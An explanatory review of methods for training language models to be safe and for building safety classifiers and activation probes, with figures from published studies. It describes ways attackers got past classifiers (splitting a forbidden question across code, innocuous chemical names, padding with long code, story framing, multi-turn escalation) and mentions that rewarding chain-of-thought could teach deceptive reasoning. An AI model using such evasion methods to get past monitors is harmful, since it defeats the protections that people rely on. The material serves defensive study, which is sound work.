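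For *Safe RLHF* (2024), Dai, Pan and colleagues had raters compare replies once for helpfulness and once for harm. They fitted a reward model to the helpfulness choices and a separate cost model to the harm choices, with costs above zero for harmful replies and below zero for harmless ones. Training then maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. The software does this by maximizing *r* − *λc*, where *r* is the reward and *c* is the cost, and raising *λ* whenever the average cost exceeds the limit. Engineers therefore don't have to guess in advance how much weight to give harm against helpfulness. Three rounds of this training on Alpaca, an early open model with 7 billion parameters, cut the share of harmful replies to the team's test questions from 53.1% to 2.5%. Raters also found the final model more helpful.

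The weakness of this design is that it limits only the average cost, while a provider with a billion messages a day also cares a good deal about rare high-cost replies. If 99 replies have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +90, the average is −0.09, which satisfies a limit of zero.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a two-stage method for training a less harmful assistant using a list of principles the researchers wrote. In the first stage, a model answered hostile prompts, criticized its own answers using a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of replies against the principles, and its choices replaced human ones in the harmlessness data. People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than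 one trained on human harmlessness labels, and similarly helpful. It was also less evasive, because it tended to explain its objections instead of changing the subject.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI broke the rules down much further in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They turned the desired behaviour into short true-or-false statements about a reply. A language model estimates whether each statement holds, and the reward is a weighted sum of these estimates, added to the score from a reward model for helpfulness. The following example uses invented weights and scores for the man who wants a text message that looks as if it came from his neighbour's bank.

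| Statement about the reply | Weight | Short refusal | Refusal with a lecture | Writes the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It declines the request | +1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| It apologizes briefly | +0.5 | yes | no | no |
| It lectures the user | −1.0 | no | yes | no |
| It contains a usable scam message | −3.0 | no | no | yes |
| Sum of the rules | | 1.5 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| Helpfulness score | | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
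| Total | | **1.7** | **0.1** | **−1.0** |

The short refusal scores highest, as it should. But if the last weight were −0.2 instead of −3.0, the scam message would total 1.8 and training would favour it. Mu and colleagues therefore fitted the weights to a small set of artificial replies whose correct order they knew. When the policy changes, engineers can edit a statement and refit the weights without collecting new human comparisons. Their main measure was the harmonic mean of the share of replies that were not unsafe and the share of permitted requests that the model did not refuse, so a model that refuses everything gets zero. The rule-based assistant scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety feedback, which was also safe but refused more harmless requests.

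### Teaching the assistant model the text of the policy

All three remedies put the rules into the scoring. The assistant model is trained only on examples and scores, and has to infer the rules from them. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) gave this as one reason safety training generalizes poorly to unfamiliar requests. Their method, which OpenAI used for its o-series, trains the model to recall the content policy and reason about it before answering. It applies only to reasoning models, which write a chain of thought (working notes) before replying.

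The researchers began with a reasoning model trained for helpfulness but not for safety. They gave it prompts together with the relevant part of the policy and told it to cite the policy in its reasoning. Another reasoning model, also given the policy, graded each result several times, and the researchers kept the lowest grade because a single grading might miss a fault. They then removed the policy from the prompts of the best examples and trained the model on those examples. The model therefore had to learn the policy to produce the reasoning without seeing the text.

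Reinforcement learning followed, with the same grader supplying rewards. At this stage, the grader could not see the model's chain of thought, because rewarding reasoning for looking good might have taught the model to write deceptive reasoning. The chain of thought is useful to engineers only if it remains honest.

The full policy could not be put in the system instructions because the detailed rules for a single category run to between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens (pieces of text), and the full set would not have fitted in the model's context window. When the researchers gave an untrained model summaries of all the policies, it behaved less safely than the trained model and was especially poor at following the rules on style. A long policy would also slow down every answer, including answers to questions unrelated to safety.

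| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult real requests for disallowed content: share without an unsafe reply | 80% | 90% |
| StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreaks: safety score against the most effective tenth of techniques | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous (XSTest): share not refused | 88% | 93% |
| Permitted requests to translate or edit disallowed text that the user supplied: share not refused | 28% | 89% |
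| Other requests that OpenAI's policy permits: share not refused | 69% | 84% |

By these figures, o1 was harder to misuse than GPT-4o and refused harmless requests less often. Human reviewers who graded the StrongREJECT replies gave almost the same scores as the automatic grader. However, o1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from the new method.

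Guan and colleagues also ran controlled experiments on a variant of o1-mini with a reduced training setup, adding safety data to the first stage, the second, both or neither. Each stage helped on its own, and the two together worked best against disallowed content and jailbreaks, but the safety training also increased over-refusal. This does not contradict the table, because the experiment compares the method with no safety training, while the table compares it with an older model that had already learned to refuse. However, only the table's uncontrolled comparison shows a reduction in over-refusal.

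A test on unfamiliar formats gives the best evidence that the model learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. The researchers removed every safety example that was in a foreign language or encoded, for instance with a cipher. The resulting model resisted encoded attacks on 97% of forbidden requests, compared with 65% without safety training, and scored 69% on attacks in other languages, compared with 44%. A model trained with the removed examples included did no better.

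### From refusals to safe completions

Under deliberative alignment, the model still had to sort most requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how fragile that sorting was. They asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered completely when the request was phrased as a dry technical problem, but refused in one line when the wording made the user's intent seem slightly more suspicious, even though the information requested was the same.

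Their alternative, which OpenAI built into GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the reply instead of the request. The method keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment but changes the reward to

reward = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the policy has *s* = 0, and a minor or borderline one falls in between. Invented values show why the researchers multiply:

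| Reply to the pyrotechnics question | *h* | *s* | *h* × *s* | *h* + *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| General guidance with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| General guidance, standards and licensed help | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

If the reward is the sum of the helpfulness and safety scores, a dangerous reply with full instructions scores nearly as well as a bare refusal, because its helpfulness makes up for almost all of the lost safety. Multiplying the scores instead keeps the reward for a dangerous reply low, however helpful it is.

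Multiplying the safety score by the helpfulness score creates a problem when the assistant can't safely say anything useful. If every refusal counts as completely unhelpful, refusing earns a reward of 0, the same as giving full instructions. Yuan and colleagues avoid this tie by giving credit for indirect help, such as a clear reason for the refusal or a lawful way to reach a legitimate goal, so the assistant is rewarded for refusing well.

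OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy. The rule on wrongdoing used to depend on whether the user was asking for advice or instructions, and now depends on whether the reply would make harm materially easier. An overview of common methods of car theft is now acceptable, but a procedure for stealing a car is not. A user who says he wants to blow up a building still gets a refusal, even if he asks only for general knowledge.

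For a controlled comparison, the researchers trained two models, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides their safety training. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. A reasoning model graded the replies and sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use (apparently legitimate but potentially harmful) and malicious.

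In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe replies to dual-use prompts than the refusal model and was about as safe on the other two groups of prompts. In both comparisons, safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less severe and the replies more helpful. Safety improved where the theory predicts, on requests whose purpose is unclear, which makes the result more convincing than a uniform improvement would be.

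The evidence on over-refusal is less direct. The graders rated helpfulness from 1 to 4 and averaged the ratings only over safe replies, so needless refusals lower the average but are not counted separately. Two models' averages can also cover different prompts. If the refusal model gives unsafe replies to many of the hardest prompts, its average excludes those replies, while the other model's average still includes its cautious but safe replies to the same prompts.

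*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that aims for a similar result without retraining the whole model. It adjusts the model's internal activity as the model generates a response. This makes refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### How the reward model fails

These methods all train the assistant against a score that only approximates what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimizing against such a score in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Human judgement is too expensive to consult at every step of training, so they used a large reward model in its place. They trained smaller reward models on labels from the large model, then optimized replies against the smaller ones. As optimization continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then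 fell.

For reinforcement learning, the true score followed a simple curve. If *d* is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model,

true score = *d* × (*a* − *b* ln *d*)

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, for example, the score peaks at about 2.7 when *d* is 2.7, drops to 2.0 when *d* reaches 5, and is back at zero by 7.4. Larger reward models with more training data postponed the fall. A stronger drift penalty did not improve the true score that the model could reach at a given distance, and acted much like stopping the training earlier. Engineers who watch only the reward see a line that climbs throughout. Thumbs-up ratings are a proxy too, and OpenAI had to withdraw an update of GPT-4o in 2025 after adding them to its rewards.

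Over-optimization takes time to appear, but a reward model can also be wrong from the start. If it gives high scores to some kind of manipulative reply, training will not remove such replies and may make them more common. The danger is greatest where the assistant model and the reward model share a blind spot, because the assistant writes bad replies and the reward model gives them high scores instead of correcting them.

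Developers test reward models on benchmarks of replies whose correct ranking is known. *RewardBench 2* (2025), by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, is harder than its predecessor because the reward model must pick the one good reply out of four, and scores were about 20 points lower on average. A high benchmark score predicted good results when the reward model chose the best of several finished replies. It predicted results less well for reinforcement learning, where the assistant is trained on the reward model's ratings. A reward model with a high benchmark score could still train an assistant badly, particularly if the two came from different model families.

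### Repairing the reward model first

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from work done at Amazon, deliberately searched for the shared blind spots. The assistant was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the reward model had 4 billion parameters and scored very well on RewardBench 2. An attacker model built each request from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a digital forensics expert wants help with a realistic deepfake to show a jury. The attacker also wrote a harmful reply and a safe reply to each request.

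The software then runs two checks. A judge grades the assistant's reply, and the reward model scores the two prepared replies. Sometimes only the reward model fails, by favouring the harmful text, and sometimes only the assistant does. In the worst cases both fail, and ordinary training cannot correct the mistake. After each success, the attacker becomes up to 40% more likely to reuse the ingredients that worked. The increase is larger when the reward model gave a high score, which steers the search towards cases where both fail.

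Liang and colleagues first repair the reward model using cases it scored wrongly, then train the assistant on the corrected scores. Both stages also include ordinary helpfulness data and requests that sound harmful but should be answered. The comparison model went through the same two stages with 10,800 general-purpose safety comparisons, while ARES used 4,000 cases found on this particular system.

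| Measure | Helpfulness training only | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to HarmBench attacks | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe replies to StrongREJECT attacks | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 48% | 61% | 56% |

The repair raised the reward model's accuracy on one set of adversarial pairs from 78.7% to 94.8%, but its accuracy on harmless requests that deserve an answer fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. The repaired model scored refusals slightly too highly, and the assistant's over-refusal rate also rose.

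When the researchers trained only the assistant, on 3,000 successful attacks, it reached 86% on HarmBench. The full procedure, which also repairs the reward model, reached 91% with just 2,000 cases, so more data does not explain the difference. In another experiment, leaving out the harmless examples raised safety on StrongREJECT from 97% to 99% but almost doubled refusals of harmless questions, from 10% to 19%.

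The search found a failure in 63.5% of its attempts before the repair, and a second search found one in 4.3% afterwards. The fall is large, but both searches used the same list of topics, personas, goals and tactics. It covers single messages in plain text and leaves out long conversations and tool use, where a consumer assistant has many chances to fail.

### Training all the parts together

When a reward model or judge is fixed, its mistakes persist and the assistant can exploit them. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the evaluator as well. GPT-Red's self-play updated an attacker and its defenders, while TriPlay-RL updates an attacker, a defender and an evaluator in turn, then repeats the cycle.

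The defender earns −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a reply that is both safe and useful, so it cannot do well just by refusing. The evaluator learns to tell these three kinds of reply apart by training on conversations that the other two produce, which several other models label by vote. The researchers started with 200 basic attacks and combined them with nine ways of disguising a request.

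After ten rounds, the success rate of JailbreakBench attacks on a 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6%, while the defender's scores in coding, science and mathematics barely changed. Those ability tests do not measure over-refusal, because they contain no harmless requests that sound dangerous, though the reward is a reason to expect little of it.

The evaluators are the weak point. The largest one's accuracy on a test set rose from 97.0% to 98.2%, but the version with 8 billion parameters reached only 64.3%, and the one with 4 billion 56.2%. The tests may also overstate the evaluators' accuracy, because they included only examples on which two labelling methods agreed, which probably removed the hard ones. A fixed judge makes the same mistakes each time, but Tan and colleagues warn that in a closed loop an evaluator's errors may grow from round to round.

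Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, automate the engineers' choices and leave the judge unchanged. Their software attacks the current model, tests combinations of attack data and training methods in short pilot runs, then expands and adjusts the most promising ones. GPT-4o proposes the changes. A new version replaces the old one only if it is safer and scores no more than three percentage points below the original model on both harmless requests and following instructions. The process repeats until no candidate passes.

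After training, the average success rate of X-Teaming attacks against four models fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. X-Teaming adapts its attack over several turns and was not used in the training. Among the well-known commercial and open models in the same test, GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate, at 56.7%. Two of the four trained models became more willing to answer harmless questions, while the other two became less willing, by 2.8 points each. One of those two also lost five points on a test of graduate-level science.

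The results also give some support to choosing the training method separately for each model. On one Qwen model, ReSI and MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, both cut the success rate of X-Teaming attacks from 80.5% to 17.0%. On a DeepSeek model, MAGIC had almost no effect, with 97.5% of attacks still succeeding, while ReSI cut the rate to 37.7%.

Some of the other results are less independent. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the requests they used to select versions overlap with three of their final tests, including the one for over-refusal, and that they ran each comparison once. The acceptance rule is also coarse. A version passes with one extra refusal on the 50 harmless questions, a two-point drop, but fails with two, a four-point drop, so luck could easily decide the outcome.

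Readers may want to rank the three systems by their percentages, but the graders do not agree on what a safe reply is.

| Reply to a forbidden request | Liang and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | Safe | Reward of 0 | Attack failed |
| Vague or general information about the request | Unsafe | Depends on whether the evaluator finds a risk | Attack failed |
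| Prohibited content that does not fully meet the request | Unsafe | Reward of −1 | Attack failed |
| Everything the user asked for | Unsafe | Reward of −1 | Attack succeeded |

The general guidance that OpenAI now trains its models to give would often count as a failure in ARES. ReSI can count a reply as a successful defence even if it contains plainly prohibited material, as long as it does not fully give the attacker what they wanted. A model that fails 5% of the time under ARES's stricter rule may therefore be safer than one that fails 3% of the time under ReSI's.

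### From test prompts to users

When two models differ only in their safety training, as in the controlled experiment on safe completions, any difference in their replies must come from that training or from chance. Attack tests and live monitoring cannot isolate a cause in this way. But the best-controlled comparisons tend to use small models, because each comparison requires training at least two versions. The ARES assistant has 1.7 billion parameters, and the TriPlay-RL defenders have between 4 and 14 billion. Large production models appear mostly in comparisons such as o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, where many things changed at once.

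The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Even the 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT were selected because they related to safety, so they can't be used to estimate how often a failure happens in ordinary use. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a dual-use request, and new training halves the rate of unsafe replies to such requests, from 10% to 5%. Per 100,000 messages, unsafe replies fall from 10 to 5. If the same training makes the assistant refuse 0.1% more of the other messages, it adds about 100 needless refusals. A test set made up of dangerous requests would show the drop in unsafe replies but not the added refusals.

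## Controlled tests of safety classifiers

Training makes bad replies rarer but does not eliminate them, so providers add a safety classifier. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain that Google DeepMind added one because current training does not make a model refuse harmful requests reliably enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues more generally for several layers of protection, since if one fails, another may still prevent the harm or alert staff.

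A separate classifier is also easier to evaluate than a whole assistant, because engineers can calculate its recall and false positive rate on thousands of labeled messages.

### Where the check runs

A classifier can check the user's message, the finished reply, or the reply while the assistant model is still writing it.

Checking the message is the quickest way to stop a request, because the assistant model has not written anything yet. But the message may reveal little, as with the ibuprofen question, and the classifier has to predict whether the reply will be harmful. Checking the finished reply needs no prediction, but the user either waits for the result or reads the reply before the check finishes.

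Checking a reply as it is being written avoids waiting for the full text. The software scores the text every few tokens and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold. However, the classifier has to judge unfinished text, and one false alarm cuts off a harmless answer in the middle.

Engineers choose the score above which a classifier flags text as harmful. Lowering this threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

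### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

The oldest kind of safety classifier learns from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company built those in its Moderation API, a checking service for developers. Staff collect thousands of safe and unsafe texts and label them according to a content policy, and the classifier learns to separate the two groups without being given the policy itself. If every fraudulent message in the training data mentions a bank, the classifier may pass a fraudulent message sent in the name of a parcel company.

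Such classifiers are fast and need little compute, but a change to the policy requires new labels and retraining. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is more flexible. Meta trained this language model on labelled messages and replies, and its prompt lists the forbidden categories, which developers can edit.

### Models that read the policy

Developers using gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, supply the whole policy when the check runs. The two models, which anyone can download, have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each takes a policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a decision and its reasoning. A developer who disagrees with the decision can read the reasoning and rewrite the rule. The policy doesn't have to concern safety. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use one of the models to find posts about cheating.

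The models are versions of Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses internally. The company trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding labels that matched those of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often begins with strict policies and loosens or adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Changing a policy this way takes less time than retraining a classifier.

In OpenAI's main test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the experts' labels on all of them. A model that was right 95% of the time on each of ten policies would therefore pass only about 60% of the items if its errors were independent. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models beat GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger model, on this measure. They also did slightly better on a moderation test set that OpenAI released in 2022, but slightly worse on ToxicChat, a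 public set of questions that people put to a chatbot. Accuracy on the main test combines missed harm with false alarms, so it can't be used to work out the recall or the false positive rate in the precision formula.

OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform a model that reasons from the policy. One likely reason is that the labels record many decisions about borderline cases that nobody wrote into the policy. But those labels don't exist yet for a new kind of harm, so a written rule is the only thing available.

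Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing for the product. To avoid making the user wait, the company sometimes runs the check alongside the conversation and intervenes later if the check finds something unsafe.

### Synthetic examples written from rules

A developer can also keep the fast, trained classifier and replace human labelling. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic generated training examples from a constitution, a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. When the rules change, engineers can generate new examples. The researchers also trained the classifiers on large collections of harmless text to reduce false alarms.

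The original Constitutional Classifiers system used one classifier to check the user's message and another to check the reply as the model wrote it. It was meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attack strategies that work on most of the forbidden questions in a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original system needed 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of live traffic.

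Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, then found two ways around it. One attack scattered the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and told the assistant to put them together. No piece looked harmful, so the message passed. The other told the assistant to use innocent names for chemicals, such as "food flavorings", so the reply looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the question.

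Such disguises also make the assistant less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive worse advice, but the gap between the two results suggests that a better disguise would weaken the assistant less.

The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. To compare it with the 2025 design, they paid people to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

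Testers found about half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt against the exchange classifier as against the 2025 design. Four attacks on the 2025 design got the model to answer all eight questions, and testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours to find. However, the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run.

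### Activation probes

All the classifiers so far are separate models that process the whole conversation again. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the assistant could double the cost of the service. An activation probe avoids most of this work by reusing numbers that the assistant model has already computed. At each token, the model produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

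score = *w* · *a* + *b*

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. For Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic found earlier that such probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends adding a written question about the text before reading the activations, if the provider has enough computing power. For providers that don't, the paper found that probes worked better on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates the activations into simpler components,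 than on the raw activations.

Training a probe to work during a reply is difficult when the labels describe whole replies. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless sentence and only one goes on to explain how to make a poison. Ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% chance of harm on that opening sentence. Cunningham and colleagues corrected this by weighting each position in the reply in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the probe's current score there, averaged over 16 tokens. A position with a score of +2 then counts about 55 times as much as one with a score of −2. The harmless opening barely affects training, while a confident false alarm is penalised heavily. The averaging also prevents one odd token from stopping a reply.

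The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers whose work they had not used in training. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. An attack can also fail because the assistant itself refuses, so this rate does not exactly measure the probe's recall.

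#### Long texts

Google's probes performed much less consistently. Kramár and colleagues trained them on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only the user's input. The training texts were short, but some test prompts contained more than 900,000 tokens of code with a harmful request inserted. Performance depended heavily on how each probe combined its scores for individual tokens.

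| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted towards relevant tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
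| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions, no probe | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Averaging the scores of all tokens fails on long texts because a short harmful passage barely changes the result. If 50 tokens in a million score +10 and the rest score −1, the average is still −0.999. Taking the highest score avoids this problem but makes false positives likely in long texts. If one harmless token in a million gets a very high score by chance, a harmless text of a million tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one such token. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens preserves the signal from a short harmful passage and reduces the effect of isolated errors, so Kramár and colleagues selected this type of probe for further work.

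A probe trained on long texts missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train as one trained on shorter texts.

Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one score that weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. By that score, the probe that missed 88% of long attacks beat another that missed 0.4% of them but flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts, so the overall ranking would not have revealed the problem. The weighting is defensible because attacks are rare, but an attacker who learned of the weakness would only have to paste in a lot of code to exploit it.

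### A cheap check before a costly one

Classifiers that are cheap to run make too many mistakes to block people on their own, and accurate ones cost too much to run on all traffic, so providers combine them. A cheap classifier checks everything and sends suspicious cases to a more accurate one. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers with high recall to find relevant messages, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. OpenAI also pairs simple classifiers with reasoning models in LASER, a method for choosing data for safety evaluations.

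The invented detector described earlier shows how much a second stage can help. It checked 1 billion messages, 100,000 of them harmful, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The added second stage has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged by the first stage | Also flagged by the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95,000 | 85,500 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
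| Precision | 9% | 90% |
| Share of all harmful messages | 95% | 86% |

The second stage removes 99% of the false alarms, even though its false positive rate is ten times the first stage's. At one minute per message, staff need about 1,600 hours to review the remaining messages instead of more than 18,000, but the system misses another 9,500 harmful messages.

#### When the stages make the same mistakes

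These figures assume that the two stages err independently, which is probably false, because a harmless message that the first stage wrongly flags is likely to be harder than average for the second too. For example, almost any classifier would rate a nurse's question about a lethal dose as dangerous. If the second stage wrongly flags 20% of the first stage's false alarms instead of 1%, precision falls from 90% to 30%. If it flags them all, it doesn't improve precision.

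Overlap between the two stages' errors affects recall much less than precision. If one stage catches 95% of harmful messages and the other catches 90%, the share that both catch must be between 85% and 90%. To forecast the precision of a two-stage system, engineers therefore need the second stage's false positive rate on messages that the first stage has flagged. A rate measured on ordinary messages could be far too low.

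Cunningham and colleagues found some support for combining a probe with a separate classifier. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers were with each other. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone. But this comparison used attacks, so it doesn't measure how often the probe and classifier wrongly flag the same harmless request.

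#### What two stages cost

The average computing cost of checking one exchange is

cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first check, *c*₂ is the cost of the second, and *e* is the share of exchanges that reach the second.

In Anthropic's first two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or about 43% of what running the second classifier on everything would use. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so engineers had to reduce its compute to save more. Anthropic's next system used a probe, which needs almost no compute, and passed on 5.5% of traffic, so average compute fell to about 5.5% of the second classifier's.

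The formula also shows that a provider can use a lenient first stage, but only with a much more accurate second stage. In the invented example, only 0.11% of messages reach the second stage. Suppose the engineers lower the first threshold until 5.5% of messages reach the second stage and the first stage catches 99% of the harmful ones. Total recall rises from 86% to 89%, but nearly 55 million harmless messages now reach the second stage. With a false positive rate of 1%, the second stage flags about 549,000 of them, and precision drops to 14%.

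Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, taking the cost of the 2025 design as 100.

| Design | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on message and reply (2025) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
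| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the 2025 design added 23% to the computing needed for each reply, the newest one adds a little under 1%. The two-stage design accounts for only part of this reduction, because a newer second-stage classifier with faster software had already cut the computing needed for the exchange classifier to a third.

The evidence on security is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the system with the probe were as vulnerable as the two-stage system without one, and every attempt were independent, testers would find no more than one vulnerability about half the time. Even if it were as vulnerable as the 2025 design, this would happen about 12% of the time. The questions and the payments to testers also changed partway through the series. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found an attack that got the newest system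 to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme had found one against the previous system either, but experts outside the programme eventually did, using automated tools.

Anthropic compares the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Anthropic's later version of the 2025 design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%, is a fairer comparison. The two designs in between refused less than the newest one does.

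In Google's version, the probe classifies clear cases as harmful or harmless and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. Combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probe made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues warn that the margins of error overlap for most of the combinations they tried, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

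### Legitimate requests that look dangerous

The main objection to safety classifiers is that they block people with good reasons for asking, such as a nurse who needs to know a lethal dose, a security engineer who has to understand an attack to prevent it, or a novelist who wants a convincing poisoner. Kramár and colleagues tested for this with legitimate security questions, such as a request to explain a well-known data breach. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of them, a smaller Gemini model 26%, and the selected probe 6.7%.

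Mistakes of this kind hardly affect a provider's overall figures. If one message in 1,000 is a legitimate security question and the classifier flags 6.7% of those questions, the mistakes add less than 0.007 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. A service that refuses very few messages can still frustrate everyone in one profession.

The 0.05% refusal rate in Anthropic's trial includes both justified and mistaken refusals. At that rate, the system refuses 50 of every 100,000 exchanges. If 10 of every 100,000 exchanges were harmful, at least 40 of those 50 refusals would be mistaken. Requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are presumably much rarer than that, so the share of mistaken refusals would be even higher.

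Results outside consumer chat are similarly discouraging. In *Beyond the Prompt*, the data company Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions in which its detector had flagged an AI agent's activity as dangerous. It confirmed 21 detections, a precision of about 3%, while 561 sessions were authorised engineering or security work. However, these sessions come from one company's internal use, and its staff do far more security work than most chatbot users.

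Providers have several replies to the objection. A narrow classifier inconveniences fewer people, and Anthropic's covers only weapons for which a single success could be catastrophic. Providers can also give hospitals or security firms a different policy, which is easy when the classifier reads its policy each time it runs. A flag also does not have to lead to a refusal. For self-harm, OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner's labels to decide how to respond, so a false alarm may produce a more careful answer instead of none.

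Kramár and colleagues openly accept some false alarms on legitimate security questions. When choosing thresholds, they gave each of these a weight of 2, compared with 5 for a missed attack and 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic. This protects most users from false alarms but exposes security professionals to more of them. Whether that is fair depends on how much harm the classifier prevents, which a test on labelled prompts cannot measure.

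Fiction is harder to accommodate because attackers also frame requests as stories, so a rule that allowed all such requests would help them as well as novelists. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite cyberattack requests as narratives, the selected probe missed 42% of them. A novelist and an attacker posing as one can send identical messages, which no classifier can tell apart from the text alone.

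### Longer conversations and different users

Classifiers also miss more attacks when the attack develops over several turns. The selected Gemini probe missed 8.6% of attacks that arrived in one short message, but 26% of conversations that began innocently and became malicious later, even though its training had included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate rose less, from 8.6% to 14%, which is a reason to have a language model review the cases that a probe classifies with low confidence.

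The selected probe also flagged 11% of harmless conversations that resembled these attacks, and Flash flagged 20%. These rates appear to come from only 61 conversations, so one extra mistake would change a rate by 1.6 percentage points, and the difference between the two is uncertain.

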